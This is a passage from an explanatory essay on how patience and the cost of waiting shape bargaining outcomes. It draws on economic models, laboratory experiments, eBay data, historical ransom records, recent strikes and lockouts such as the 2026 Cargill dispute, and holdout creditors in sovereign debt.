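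Such small payments matter because waiting costs each side so little. Aruna has no reason to accept them once the dispute has begun, so Mohan needs a contract that already provides for them or a court that can order them. He can also share his own costs with others. Schelling notes that unions that pool their strike funds each have less visible reason to avoid a strike.

Sometimes the two sides can affect each other's income while they bargain. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, show that in such cases a small chance that a side is a commitment type can lead to a definite split, which depends on what each side would earn during the dispute.

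For example, suppose two equally patient firms could share profits of £100,000 a month by agreeing to stop a price war. While it continues, the first earns £20,000 a month and the second £10,000. They would divide the extra £70,000 equally, giving the first firm £55,000 and the second £45,000. If the second firm can cut its prices further, so that each earns only £5,000 during the war, they divide an extra £90,000 and end up with £50,000 each. The second firm gains from this threat because the price cut would reduce its own profits by £5,000 a month and its rival's by £15,000. But if it cuts prices and they don't settle quickly, both earn less until they do.

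### When the patient side commits too

The main objection to these tactics is that Aruna can use most of them too. She can make her own bet, hire her own inflexible agent or build a reputation for never giving way. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, study two sides who can each try to bind themselves at a small cost. If these attempts never fail, either one side takes the whole surplus or conflict is highly likely.

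Suppose instead that each attempt works half the time, and that Aruna and Mohan both try to commit to taking nearly all of the £20,000. A quarter of the time both succeed, and there is no sale. Half the time only one succeeds and gets nearly everything. In the remaining quarter both fail, and they bargain as usual, with £16,667 going to Aruna and £3,333 to Mohan. On average, Aruna gets £9,167 and Mohan £5,833, so they waste £5,000 between them. Yet each gains by trying, whatever the other does, provided that trying costs little. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey of such models, concludes that uncertain commitments can make waste unavoidable even when the two sides have no secrets from each other.

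Delay can also waste part of the surplus. In Abreu and Gul's model, if two equally patient sides are equally likely to be stubborn and each demands 60%, they lose at least 20% of the surplus on average. If each demands 75%, they lose at least half. Almost all of this loss comes from waiting, since the two sides rarely fail to agree. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, that happens only once in 10,000 negotiations.

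In the example of Aruna and Mohan, Mohan, the impatient side, still gains from the contest because he had so little to lose. If commitments were more reliable, with each attempt working 90% of the time, both would succeed in 81% of cases, and Mohan would average only £1,833, less than he would get as the impatient side in bargaining without commitments. Schelling observes that two sides who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can stake its reputation on a public demand. Aruna would want such an agreement in either case, but Mohan would want it only if commitments were reliable enough to hurt him too.

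## Experiments and market records of human bargaining

Rubinstein's model implies that a small difference in patience can decide who gets most of the surplus. When people bargain under similar rules in experiments, the more patient side usually gains a few per cent of the money or nothing, and the most common proposal is an equal split. The results differ from the prediction partly because of how people react to unequal offers, and partly because of how the experimenters penalized delay. They cannot keep students in a laboratory for months, so they have to use some penalty other than a long wait.

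### Sums that shrink

The simplest experimental method is to reduce the money after each refusal. In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had pairs of students divide 100 pence in a game with two rounds. If the second player refused the opening offer, only 25 pence remained, and the second player proposed how to divide it. Refusing was therefore worth about 25 pence, so the theory predicts an opening offer of about that much. The most common offer was 50 pence. The researchers then had the second players make the opening offer in a new game, and the most common offer fell to about 25 pence. These students had apparently worked out how little a refusal was worth. But the instructions had asked everyone to maximise their winnings, which may have discouraged generosity.

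In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth ran bargaining games in which the money could shrink at different rates for the two players, including the three-round game solved earlier. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, repeated three of these games with 150 students in Norway and Denmark.

| Rounds | Proposer's δ | Responder's δ | Predicted opening offer | Average opening offer |
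|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 45.4% |

In the three-round game, the proposer also makes the last offer. Removing that advantage should have raised the opening offer by 24 points, but the average fell by one. Making the responder more patient should have added another 20 points, but it added three. Two of the researchers' four statistical tests detected that rise. Ochs and Roth had found no response to either change. The average offer was between 42% and 45% in every game, so its closeness to the theory's prediction of 40% is probably a coincidence.

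Responders' behaviour helps to explain these offers. With a discount factor of 0.4, even the entire 100 points in the next round would be worth only 40 to the responder, so anyone who refuses 41 points is certain to lose money. Ochs and Roth noticed that people who refused an offer usually made a counteroffer that was worth even less to them. They seemed willing to lose money to avoid an unfair deal. Even a selfish proposer who expects this should offer nearly half, so we can't tell from the offers alone how many proposers care about fairness and how many only fear refusal.

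Removing the last round doesn't bring people much closer to the theory. Eythan Weg, Amnon Rapoport and Dan Felsenthal tried this in 1990 with fixed discount factors. Heggedal and McKay list their experiment among several in which equal splits were the most common outcome and people sometimes refused smaller shares. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave the players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. They could predict rather well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous agreement by assuming that players seek only a short-run improvement. To predict how far above or below it would be, they also had to assume that people tend to refuse unequal offers.

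### Money that comes later

A shrinking sum may be a poor substitute for actual waiting. Players have to multiply by 0.4 or 0.6 to respond to it correctly, while most people know how they feel about getting paid next month without doing any arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Paola Manzini used real delays. Manzini first measured each participant's discount factor, then had pairs play a two-round game that paid the next day if they agreed at once and a month later if they didn't. Proposers learned their opponent's discount factor before making an offer, but their offers were almost unrelated to it. Manzini concluded that the task of bargaining makes people forget about time.

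That conclusion depends on the measurements, and researchers disagree about how to measure discount factors. A patient person may also be more cautious or more concerned about fairness. Kim and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning the cost of delay at random. They recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, and had pairs divide $50 by alternating offers with no last round. Each student played ten games and was paid for one chosen at random.

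The players did all their bargaining in a single session of about an hour and a half, so a refusal took only seconds. But each refusal delayed the money from any later agreement by a week for some players and a month for others. If a weekly player and a monthly player agreed in the third round, the weekly player was paid after two weeks and the monthly player after two months. Both knew these delays from the start. The first proposer was chosen at random, and each refusal carried a 25% risk that the game would end with nothing for either player.

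On average, weekly players opened by asking for 54.1% of the money and monthly players for 52.1%. In the last five games the gap widened to 3.2 points, or $1.60 out of $50. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so patience helped, but about half of all opening proposals were equal splits.

The 25% risk probably accounts for much of the small effect, since a shared risk shrinks the advantage of patience. Suppose the students valued a payment 1% less for a week's delay and 4% less for a month's. Without the risk, Rubinstein's formula gives opening demands of 81% for weekly players and 20% for monthly players. The risk multiplies both discount factors by 0.75, which changes the demands to 60% and 55%. The predicted gap is then about five points, compared with the two or three observed. The size of the demands departed further from the theory, since both types of player asked for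 close to half.

A weekly player who cared only about money had little reason to ask for more than an equal split. Monthly players accepted 95.5% of equal splits, so proposing $25 each was worth at least $23.88 on average, while weekly players averaged $23.76. Weekly players still became more demanding as the session went on, perhaps because they were testing how much they could get.

The advantage faded when Kim and colleagues added a week's wait to every payment. Weekly and monthly players then both asked for 53.2% on average. Among those who asked for more than half, weekly players still asked for more, so the advantage may have shrunk rather than disappeared. The extra wait made the payment schedules harder to compare, and Kim and colleagues suspect that confused players chose an equal split because it was safe. People may also be more generous with money they will get later.

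In another treatment, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player was always paid a week later than the other. The player with the later payments asked for 53.3% on average, and the other asked for 51.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that people exploit an opponent's present bias, which weakens a player's bargaining position only if that player could be paid today.

Fairness could produce the same pattern, because a player who gets $25 next week may feel entitled to a little more than someone who gets $25 today. Kim and colleagues reply that if many people thought this way, the players without the extra wait would often have offered more than half. Those players did so in only about 9% of their proposals in the first five games and 4% in the last five. This weakens the fairness explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people tend to favour whichever idea of fairness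 gives them more.

Heggedal and McKay used the same method of postponing payment in games with a fixed last round and no risk of collapse. From participants' choices between sooner and later payments, they also estimated an average discount factor of 0.870 for a week and 0.836 for a month. The first week of delay therefore reduced a payment's value to participants by 13%, and the next three weeks reduced it by only about 4% more.

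With two rounds, proposers offered 46.4% on average when a refusal would delay the responder's money by a month, and 49.5% when it would delay it by a week. Both offers were far below the predicted 83.6% and 87.0%, but the difference between them, 3.1 points, was close to the predicted 3.4. This match may be luck, since offers in the shrinking-sum games also moved by three points when they should have moved by 20, and again only two of the four tests detected a change. Adding a third round, which lets the proposer make the last offer, should have cut the opening offer from 83.6% to 10.9%. The actual average fell only from 46.4% to 44.5%, so people seem to have paid even less attention to who would make the last offer than to patience.

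Responders refused 28% to 36% of opening offers when delay meant real waiting, compared with 12% to 23% when delay shrank the sum instead. Heggedal and McKay suggest that people were less sure of each other's patience when they had to wait, which fits the theory of private information.

Another version, run online, had a real week between rounds. Average offers were 44.4% with three rounds and 45.6% with two, compared with theoretical predictions of 9.5% and 89.3%. But each game was worth only $5, and so many participants failed to return (42% in the longer game and 53% in the shorter) that the researchers had to use automated replies. We still know little about how people bargain when they actually have to wait between rounds.

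### Stubbornness, exit and deadlines

Other experiments have tested the theories in which people win by outlasting each other. In 2015, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer published a test of Abreu and Gul's theory of reputation. They added computer players that never lowered a fixed demand, and they told the participants about them. The participants became more likely to make the same demands, as the theory predicts, although their behaviour differed from its predictions in other ways.

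In 2013, Ryan Oprea, Bart Wilson and Arthur Zillante reported on thousands of laboratory wars of attrition based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit. The less efficient firm usually left first, and firms left at about the times the theory predicts. People may follow the theory more closely here because two firms that both want a whole market have no equal split to settle on.

Deadlines also affect behaviour much as the theory suggests. Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found in 1988 that bargainers with a fixed time limit reached many agreements in the final seconds. Waiting that long is risky. In one experiment with buyers and sellers, about a quarter of the pairs who could have gained from a trade failed to agree. In *Bargaining and Deadlines* (2025), Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler designed a follow-up with 384 participants, half of whom have payoffs that shrink slightly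 during the talks. The time limit is either exactly 90 seconds or up to 16 seconds longer, so they can compare the effect of a small cost of delay with the effect of not knowing when time will run out.

### Patience on eBay

Laboratory experiments have low stakes and mostly student participants, whereas on eBay ordinary buyers and sellers bargain over things they actually want, under rules close to Rubinstein's. A seller who turns on the site's Best Offer feature lists a price and invites offers. Each side can then make up to three offers, each of which expires after 48 hours. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied 88 million such listings from 2012 and 2013, of which 25 million received an offer.

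The researchers inferred buyers' patience from their shipping choices because nobody had measured their discount factors. Some buyers could choose a delivery speed at checkout, and those who took the slowest option showed that they would rather wait than pay for faster delivery. For each product, Backus and colleagues calculated a usual price from sales of the same item, in the same condition, where the seller didn't allow bargaining. Among used goods, buyers who chose slow shipping negotiated prices lower by 7.2% of the usual price. After the researchers allowed for both sides' bargaining experience, the difference was 5.7%. On a used camera that normally sells for $100, a patient buyer would save about $6 or $7.

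Patience is only one possible reason. A buyer who is on a tight budget, or who doesn't want the item very much, might also haggle harder and refuse to pay for fast shipping. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, say only that slow shippers "may indeed be more patient". Used goods with the same product code also vary in quality, and people may be in less of a hurry to receive a scratched camera than a perfect one.

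New goods are a better test in that respect because every copy is the same. Among these, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between slow and fast shippers. They attribute this to new products having well-known market prices, which leave less to bargain over. That is plausible, but we would also expect this result if differences in quality caused the pattern in used goods. Either way, shipping choice alone explains only about 0.05% of the variation in used-good prices.

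Fairness also affects eBay bargaining. Buyers and sellers don't know each other's valuations, so they can't divide the surplus equally. Instead, they often split the difference between the last two offers. If a seller lists a lamp for $100 and a buyer offers $60, the buyer is more likely to accept a counter-offer of $80 than a lower one of $78. Backus and Tadelis point out that a bargainer who expects this should start from an extreme position. The 2020 journal version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* concludes that existing theories neither include nor explain such norms.

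They also found signs of fixed bargaining costs. When an item costs less than $50, buyers are more likely to pay the asking price, and sellers are more likely to accept an offer than to haggle. For a $20 item, the trouble of writing another offer probably matters more than any discounting. People may therefore bargain differently over large sums, so we should be careful about applying results from $5 or even $50 experiments to the sale of a house.

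### Slow replies

Signalling theory predicts that a slow reply will make a bargainer look strong. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, tested this with the same eBay records. Comparing slow and fast replies directly would be misleading, because people may take longer over unusual items or difficult opponents. Fong and Waisman therefore predicted each delay from how long the same person had taken in an earlier negotiation with a different opponent over a different item. They assume that the two delays are related for reasons such as how much time the person is spending online that week. Using the earlier delay removes the influence of the current item and opponent, but people who are always slow may also differ from others in ways besides speed.

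Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counter-offer. Doubling that delay reduced the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, or 4.4%, and raised the final price by about 74 cents relative to the buyer's first offer. Most of the lost sales came from buyers who declined instead of making another offer. By a rough calculation from these averages, the slower reply pays only if the seller gains less than about $16 from the sale, because above that the risk of losing the buyer outweighs the extra 74 cents.

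When buyers doubled their average delay of 6.1 hours, sellers became less likely to make a counter-offer, 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept, and slightly more likely to decline. The delay had no detectable effect on the final price or the chance of a sale.

These reactions fit Cramton's model, in which a bargainer who stands to gain less waits longer. But Fong and Waisman can't tell whether opponents take a slow reply as a sign of patience or of a low valuation. Some buyers may also lose interest while they wait.

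### Ransoms in Algiers

An older market gives clearer evidence that delay affects price. Between the 16th and 19th centuries, pirates based in North Africa captured sailors and coastal villagers and sold them as slaves. Families in Spain raised money to free them, and Catholic religious orders took the money to Algiers and negotiated with the owners. In *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) collected notaries' records of 22 of these missions, which freed 4,680 captives between 1575 and 1692.

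The owners could guess at a captive's social rank from his clothes, his body and what other captives said, but they didn't know how much money his family had sent. The negotiators tried to keep the amount secret. They visited as many captives as possible, partly to hide which ones they had come for, and were instructed to "pretend to not be interested" in those they most wanted. If a price was too high, they sometimes left a captive for a later mission.

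On average, ransoms were about 1% lower for each extra year in captivity, but this figure is hard to interpret. The Spanish may have left less valuable captives until last, which would make delay look more effective than it was. Owners may also have held out longer over valuable captives, which would hide the effect of delay.

Ambrus and colleagues used the distance from a captive's home town to the ports and to the negotiators' cities to separate the effect of waiting from the captive's value. News and money travelled at most about 13 kilometres a day, so a captive from a remote town usually waited longer for reasons unrelated to how much his family would pay. The owners couldn't distinguish this delay from a deliberate one. They estimate that an extra year in captivity reduced the ransom by roughly 8%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 14%. In 1667 the negotiators freed Juan Antonio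 Sandier of Valladolid for 160 pesos after 15 months in captivity. At 8% a year, leaving him there for another year would have saved about 13 pesos.

The main objection is that remote families may have been poorer, and owners could have been responding to signs of poverty. For about 900 captives, the researchers knew how much money had come from home. When they compared captives who had received similar amounts, the estimate barely changed. Captives also lose value as they age, but being a year older at capture reduced the ransom by only about 1%. Captivity could have worn people down faster than ageing does, though according to historical accounts, owners took care of captives they hoped to ransom.

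Concern for fairness is also a less likely explanation here than in the laboratory. Ambrus and colleagues assume that professional negotiators and slave owners cared only about their own payoffs.

These records support the theory of delay as a signal, but they don't show that the more patient side wins. The owners lowered their prices because a long wait suggested that nobody would pay much for the captive. When the researchers fitted a bargaining model to the data, they gave both sides the same discount rate. They estimated that the Spanish got 54% of the surplus and the owners 32%, while delay destroyed 14%. As in the Coase conjecture, the owners earned less because they couldn't commit to a price. The model implies that they would have earned more if they had jointly made a single final offer for each captive, or sold captives in groups of ten.

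Evidence from Somali piracy hints that lower running costs help the side that holds the hostages. *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate*, in Nautilus, describes a study in which well-organised pirate groups, who could afford to keep a ship and its crew during long talks, got larger ransoms than amateurs. However, larger and newer ships also brought higher ransoms, and the better-organised pirates may have been the ones who captured them.

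## Strikes and lockouts

Suppose a union strikes for six weeks and then signs for a 4% rise. If both sides had foreseen this, they would have signed for 4% at the start and avoided losing six weeks' income. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who discussed strikes in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). If a theory could predict exactly how a strike would end, both sides would have a reason to settle without one. Hicks blamed most strikes on bad negotiating, though he thought unions might also strike now and then to keep the threat believable.

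The players in Rubinstein's model settle at once. Real strikes can last for months, so either the two sides don't know something important about each other or they can't find a way to end the dispute.

### Two explanations

In a war of attrition, each side sticks to its figure and hopes the other will give in. Say the union wants £50 a week more for each worker and the firm offers £30. If each side gives in at random at a constant rate, a strike in its tenth week is as likely to end in the next few days as one in its first week. The union is also as likely to win a long strike as a short one, so the final wage shouldn't depend on how long the strike lasted. This explanation is incomplete without a reason why neither side proposes £40. In Abreu and Gul's model of reputation, neither does because even a small concession would prove that it is flexible.

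The other explanation is that the firm knows how profitable it is and the union doesn't. Suppose the firm makes either £300 or £60 a week from each worker at the old wage, and the new contract will run for 150 weeks. The union demands a raise of £50 a week but would settle for £30 after a long enough strike. The lower raise would save the firm £20 a week, or £3,000 per worker over the contract. A profitable firm loses £270 per worker in each week of a strike, so if the strike would last more than about 11 weeks, it does better to pay the £50 at once. An unprofitable firm loses only £30 per worker each week, so it accepts the strike to get the lower raise.

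| | Both sides quit at random | The strike tests the firm's profits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of settlement as the strike goes on | Constant | Depends on the range of possible profits |
| Wages after longer strikes | No different on average | Lower |
| Strikes when a stoppage costs both sides more | Shorter | Shorter |

In *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, Kennan and Wilson (1989) compared predictions like these with the general features of strikes in Canada and the United States. They divided the second explanation into screening, in which the union keeps lowering its demand until the firm accepts, and signalling, in which the firm holds out to prove that it can't pay.

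Screening has the same weakness as the seller's position in the Coase conjecture. In the example, a firm that refuses £50 on the first day has shown that it is unprofitable, and the union would gain by asking for £30 on the second. But a profitable firm that expected this would also refuse £50. Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, notes that hidden profitability therefore can't explain long strikes by itself if the two sides can make offers very frequently. He shows that substantial strikes are possible if there is a small delay between offers and the firm's profitability may start to decline during the strike, as it might once customers find other suppliers.

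### Strike records

John Kennan's 1985 study of contract strikes in US manufacturing between 1968 and 1976 found that the strikes lasted longer in business downturns. Econometrics students often use a small part of his data, described by Quantargo, which covers 62 strikes from June of each year and records how far manufacturing output was above or below its trend. In June 1970, with output about 4% below trend, the 11 strikes lasted an average of 89 days. In June 1974, with output about 6% above trend, the 18 strikes averaged 24 days.

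This fits the idea that people settle sooner when they lose more by waiting, since a firm with a full order book loses more from each day of a strike. Both explanations predict it, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

The timing of settlements is a little more informative. Of the 62 strikes, 34 ended within 30 days, and half of the remaining 28 ended in the next 30. Only 3 of the 14 still going ended in the third month, but 7 of the last 11 ended in the fourth. If concession rates were constant, roughly the same fraction of the remaining strikes would have ended each month. But the sample is small, and if the easy disputes end first, the overall settlement rate will fall over time even if each strike's own rate is constant.

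The two explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about wages. In a 1990 study of Canadian union contracts, David Card found no systematic relation between strikes and wages. Sheena McConnell found that wages in US contracts were slightly lower after longer strikes. These results seem to count against the hidden-profitability explanation, but the effect it predicts is also small. In the example, an 11-week strike lowers the wage by £20. If the workers earn £600 a week, that is about 0.3% for each week of the strike, and wages differ between contracts by far more than this for other reasons.

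American strikes from the 1880s look more like wars of attrition. Card and Craig Olson studied about 2,000 of them in *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*. Most ended either with a substantial raise or with the workers returning at their old wage. We would expect this if strikes usually ended with one side giving up, but not if the union gradually lowered its demand. Modern settlements are rarely so clear-cut, so the same explanation may not work for both periods.

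A strike may also affect the next negotiation. Card (1987), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Strike Activity*, found that after a strike of two weeks or less, the chance of another strike in the next round was 10 percentage points higher than after a peaceful settlement. After a longer strike, it was 5 to 7 points lower. Perhaps during a long strike each side learns how much the other can bear, or both sides use up their savings.

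### Staying at work without a contract

When a union's contract expires in the United States, its members can strike, or they can usually keep working on the old terms while talks continue and put pressure on the employer in other ways. In 1992, Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy added this choice to a model in which the union is unsure what the firm can pay. They tested the model on about 5,000 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Workers went on strike in roughly a tenth of these negotiations and stayed on the job after the contract expired in nearly half.

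The choice between striking and staying on the job depends on how much workers would lose by each. Workers who stay still receive the old wage, so they lose little by waiting if that wage is good. If inflation has eroded it, they lose more by staying and less by striking. Cramton and Tracy found that strikes were more likely after real wages had fallen. Strikes were also more likely after unemployment had fallen, perhaps because strikers could then find temporary work more easily. Because workers can also wait on the job, a count of strikes alone misses most of the disputes in which the two sides were testing each other's patience.

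### Paying for a longer fight

Stockpiles and strike funds reduce the losses from a stoppage, but they can also obscure the relation between wages and strike length. A firm with a month's stock loses little in the first month of a strike and a lot in the second, so workers may get better terms from a strike that lasts into the second month than from one that ends early.

A strike usually costs a firm more when it has rivals, because they take its customers. In 1958, six US airlines dealt with this by agreeing that if one of them was struck, the others would pay it the extra revenue they gained from the strike. Congress ended the arrangement in 1978.

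When a union loses less by waiting, it may strike more as well as win better terms. In *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, Tracy (1986) studied major US negotiations from 1973 to 1977 using a model in which the union is uncertain about the firm's future profits. The model predicts that strike activity rises when bargaining costs the union less. Robert Hutchens, David Lipsky and Robert Stern later found more strikes in US states where strikers could more easily draw generous unemployment benefits. But states with strong unions may be more likely to pass generous rules, so this comparison doesn't prove that the benefits caused the strikes.

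Unemployment benefits can also be an unreliable way for workers to hold out. By October 23, 2026, BP had locked about 800 workers out of its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, for 218 days (Buganski, 2026, *BP Whiting lockout reaches 218 days*). BP appealed against their benefits, and *They’re Trying to Starve Us*, in In These Times, reported that the appeal could force them to return money they had already received. A judge ruled in BP's favour in November (Buganski, 2026, *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*), and nearly 700 workers may have to repay. If they do, the benefits will have worked like a loan, which helps people who would otherwise run out of cash but doesn't reduce what the lockout finally costs them.

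Employers can lower their costs during a strike by hiring replacement workers. Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, estimate that a US ban on replacement workers would have raised the share of negotiations from 1982 to 1989 that led to strikes by 3 percentage points, or 30%. This is a prediction from their model, since no such ban existed.

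Cramton, Tracy and Morley Gunderson studied large private-sector negotiations in Canada between 1967 and 1993, and found that wages were higher and strikes were longer and more frequent where the law banned replacement workers. They estimated that union members were better off under a ban even after losing pay during strikes. Quebec's ban began in 1978 and the next ones only in 1993, so the estimate rests mostly on Quebec, which may have differed from other provinces in ways other than its labour law.

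Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the cost of waiting affects the terms. A ban on replacement workers makes a strike more expensive for the firm, and the workers end up with higher pay. The result also counts against the equilibrium in which both sides quit at random. In that equilibrium, a higher cost for the firm makes the union quit sooner, so strikes should have become shorter and the union should have lost more of them. The longer strikes fit better with the union not knowing how profitable the firm is. Without replacements, a firm's losses in a strike depend more on its profits, so the union has more to find out.

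### A strike that saved the employer money

In 2026, about 170 employees of Chisago County, Minnesota, struck for 122 days. They won a raise of 20.5% over three years and a move to the Teamsters union's health plan, according to The Militant's *Chisago County Teamsters win contract after 122-day strike* (2026). The county's plan made a family pay the first $10,000 of its medical costs each year, compared with $1,500 under the union's.

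Each striker lost about a third of a year's pay, not counting any strike pay. They would earn that back within the three years only if the strike raised their pay and benefits by an average of 11% of salary above what the county would otherwise have given them. A family with high medical bills could save up to $8,500 a year from the lower deductible alone, while a healthy single worker might never recover the loss.

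The county lost no sales and saved the strikers' wages, so on money alone we would expect it to hold out longer than its employees. But its residents lost services, including help from social workers, and could complain to the elected commissioners who were negotiating the contract. The union also survived an attempt to remove it as the representative of one group of workers. If the attempt had succeeded, the county might have won by waiting.

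### The Cargill lockout

The food company Cargill stopped slaughtering cattle at its beef plant in Fort Morgan, Colorado, on April 23, 2026, while it negotiated with the local Teamsters branch. It kept paying more than 1,700 workers to stay home. On May 19, the workers voted by a large majority to reject what Cargill called its "last, best and final" offer, which it valued at $33.4 million over five years (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The offer would have raised pay by a total of $2.15 an hour over those five years, according to The Militant's *Locked-out Cargill workers vote up five-year contract in Colorado* (2026). Cargill locked the workers out on May 20, although they had never voted to strike.

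The lockout lasted 89 days. We estimate that the workers lost about $24 million in wages, or $14,000 each, based on the annual payroll of $97.1 million in Pork Business' *Cargill Initiates Lockout at Fort Morgan Beef Plant After Contract Rejection*. For most of the lockout, however, the union gave each worker about $1,250 a week, as HPPR's *Cargill meatpackers in Fort Morgan, Colorado expected to take another vote* (2026) reported. That was more than the $992 they would have earned for a 40-hour week at the average wage. If everyone drew this money until August 3, it cost the union about $23 million. Cargill also cut off the workers' health insurance in May.

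Cargill's losses are harder to estimate. It paid about $7 million in wages to workers it kept at home before the lockout. Once the lockout began, it saved their pay and sent the cattle to its plants in Kansas, Nebraska and Texas. The union put the plant's usual output at 2,500 cattle a day, and the newspaper put the previous year's at about 4,000. At those rates, the plant would have processed between 200,000 and 330,000 cattle from April 23 to August 17, so each extra $10 it cost to process an animal elsewhere would add $2 million to $3.3 million to Cargill's losses. US cattle were also unusually scarce, and Tom Polansek reported for Reuters that a competitor, Tyson Foods, had closed a beef plant in Nebraska that year. The industry may therefore have had more plants than it needed, in which case an idle plant would have cost Cargill less than in a normal year.

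The town lost money too. Cargill was Fort Morgan's largest water and electricity customer, and Denver7's *Cargill lockout in Fort Morgan reaches 77 days* reports that, according to the city manager, the city's losses were approaching several million dollars.

On July 28, the negotiators agreed on a deal with more money than the May offer, according to a union official cited in Drovers' *Cargill Lockout Continues*. The members narrowly rejected it on August 3. Strike pay then fell to the normal rate ($125 a week from the local branch plus five times a member's dues). Within ten days, 1,000 workers had signed a petition to vote again. On August 17, a large majority approved a contract. In *Fort Morgan meatpackers vote “yes” on Cargill contract* (Chuang, 2026), union officials said there had been some gains but it was "time to go back to work".

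Neither side disclosed the final terms. Earlier in August, the union's chief negotiator had said that bringing some of the raise forward gained workers an average of $1,700 to $1,800 compared with Cargill's contracts in other states. That gain, if the final contract kept it, was worth about an eighth of the wages each worker lost.

Waiting became more expensive for the workers in the two weeks before they gave in, but other changes in those weeks may also explain why they did. HPPR reported that some members hadn't understood what they were voting on, because the workforce speaks 26 dialects, and that a visit from a national union official cleared up some of the confusion. People feared that the plant would never reopen, which is a risk of losing the deal rather than a running cost of waiting. They may also have become convinced that Cargill had no more money to offer. The union had also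 suggested a change to the contract, so the second vote may not have been on the same terms.

The vote before the drop in strike pay had also been close, so a few changed minds could have reversed the result even if the pay had stayed the same. The negotiators had recommended the July deal while members were still receiving the higher payments. The bargaining models treat a union as one player, but here the leaders wanted to settle before the members did.

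A nearby strike that spring adds to the doubt. About 3,800 workers at a JBS beef plant in Greeley, Colorado, faced the same kind of national offer, struck for three weeks, and won a cap on health insurance premiums that the national contract lacked. At Cargill's average wage, they would have lost about $3,000 each, much less than the Fort Morgan workers lost before counting strike pay. We can't attribute the difference to patience either, because the Greeley workers belonged to a different union and chose when to stop work.

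Even a large collection of strikes and lockouts would be misleading because it would leave out negotiations that were settled before anyone stopped work. If everyone can see that a union has no savings or that a firm can't survive a month without sales, the weaker side has good reason to settle early. The negotiations that become strikes or lockouts are probably the ones in which both sides had similar costs of waiting, or in which at least one side misjudged those costs.

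## Holdout creditors in sovereign debt

Disputes over defaulted government debt can last more than a decade, compared with 89 days for the Cargill lockout, and some creditors specialise in outlasting governments. The American hedge fund Elliott Management sued Argentina in 2003 through its subsidiary NML Capital. In 2016 it received $2.42 billion for bonds that had probably cost it about $177 million. Elliott also benefited from a low purchase price, a powerful court order and a favourable change of government, so the outcome was not clearly due to patience alone.

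### Why one creditor can refuse

A government that can't or won't pay its bonds usually makes an exchange offer, asking bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones that pay less or pay later. The share of the claim that a creditor loses is called the haircut. When a company fails, a bankruptcy court can pause lawsuits and make a minority of creditors accept a plan that the majority supports. No court can do this for a government. Older bonds under New York law also required every holder's consent to a cut in what the government owed.

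A holdout creditor refuses a debt restructuring that others accept and presses for fuller payment. It keeps its original claim and gains from the others' concessions. Suppose a government owes $100 billion and can afford to pay $33 billion. If the holders of $90 billion accept 25 cents on the dollar, the government pays them $22.5 billion and can pay the other $10 billion in full. If everyone refuses, it can pay only 33 cents for each dollar of debt.

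For centuries, holding out achieved little because creditors couldn't sue a foreign government. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) describes how this changed. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 allowed lawsuits over foreign governments' commercial dealings, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that issuing bonds counted as commercial. Governments could still object that a creditor had bought the debt in order to sue, but this defence weakened in the 1990s and effectively disappeared in 2004, after hedge funds lobbied against it. Creditors can now win judgments fairly easily. Collecting the money is harder, because governments keep most of their assets at home and the law protects many of those abroad.

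### When refusing pays

In a simple model by Schumacher and colleagues, a creditor sues if its chance of winning, minus its legal costs as a share of the claim, is greater than the share it would get by accepting the offer. If the offer is 25 cents on the dollar and the lawsuit costs 10 cents, the creditor sues if its chance of winning is more than 35%.

That calculation ignores the delay before payment. Unpaid claims usually keep earning interest, which makes up for some or all of the delay. In the table below, the claim grows by 8% a year, the lawsuit takes 14 years, and the legal costs still have a present value of 10 cents.

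| Creditor's discount rate | Chance of winning needed to refuse 25 cents | Chance needed to refuse 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 47% |
| 8% | 35% | 70% |
| 12% | 58% | Never worth refusing |
| 15% | 84% | Never worth refusing |

A creditor that discounts at less than 8% gains from delay if it has a good enough chance of collecting in the end. The table also suggests that larger haircuts should lead to more lawsuits, as Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein found in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*

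The price the creditor paid for the bond doesn't enter this calculation, so a pension fund that paid 100 cents on the dollar and a hedge fund that paid 29 face the same choice between the offer and the lawsuit. But the price lets holders who can't wait sell to those who can, and a buyer who paid little has little to lose if the lawsuit fails.

### Argentina and NML

Argentina defaulted at the end of 2001. Elliott bought much of its Argentine debt in 2001 and 2002, when the bonds were trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Schumacher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Martín Guzmán that Elliott paid $177 million in all. The bonds had a face value of $617 million, so the estimate works out to about 29 cents on the dollar.

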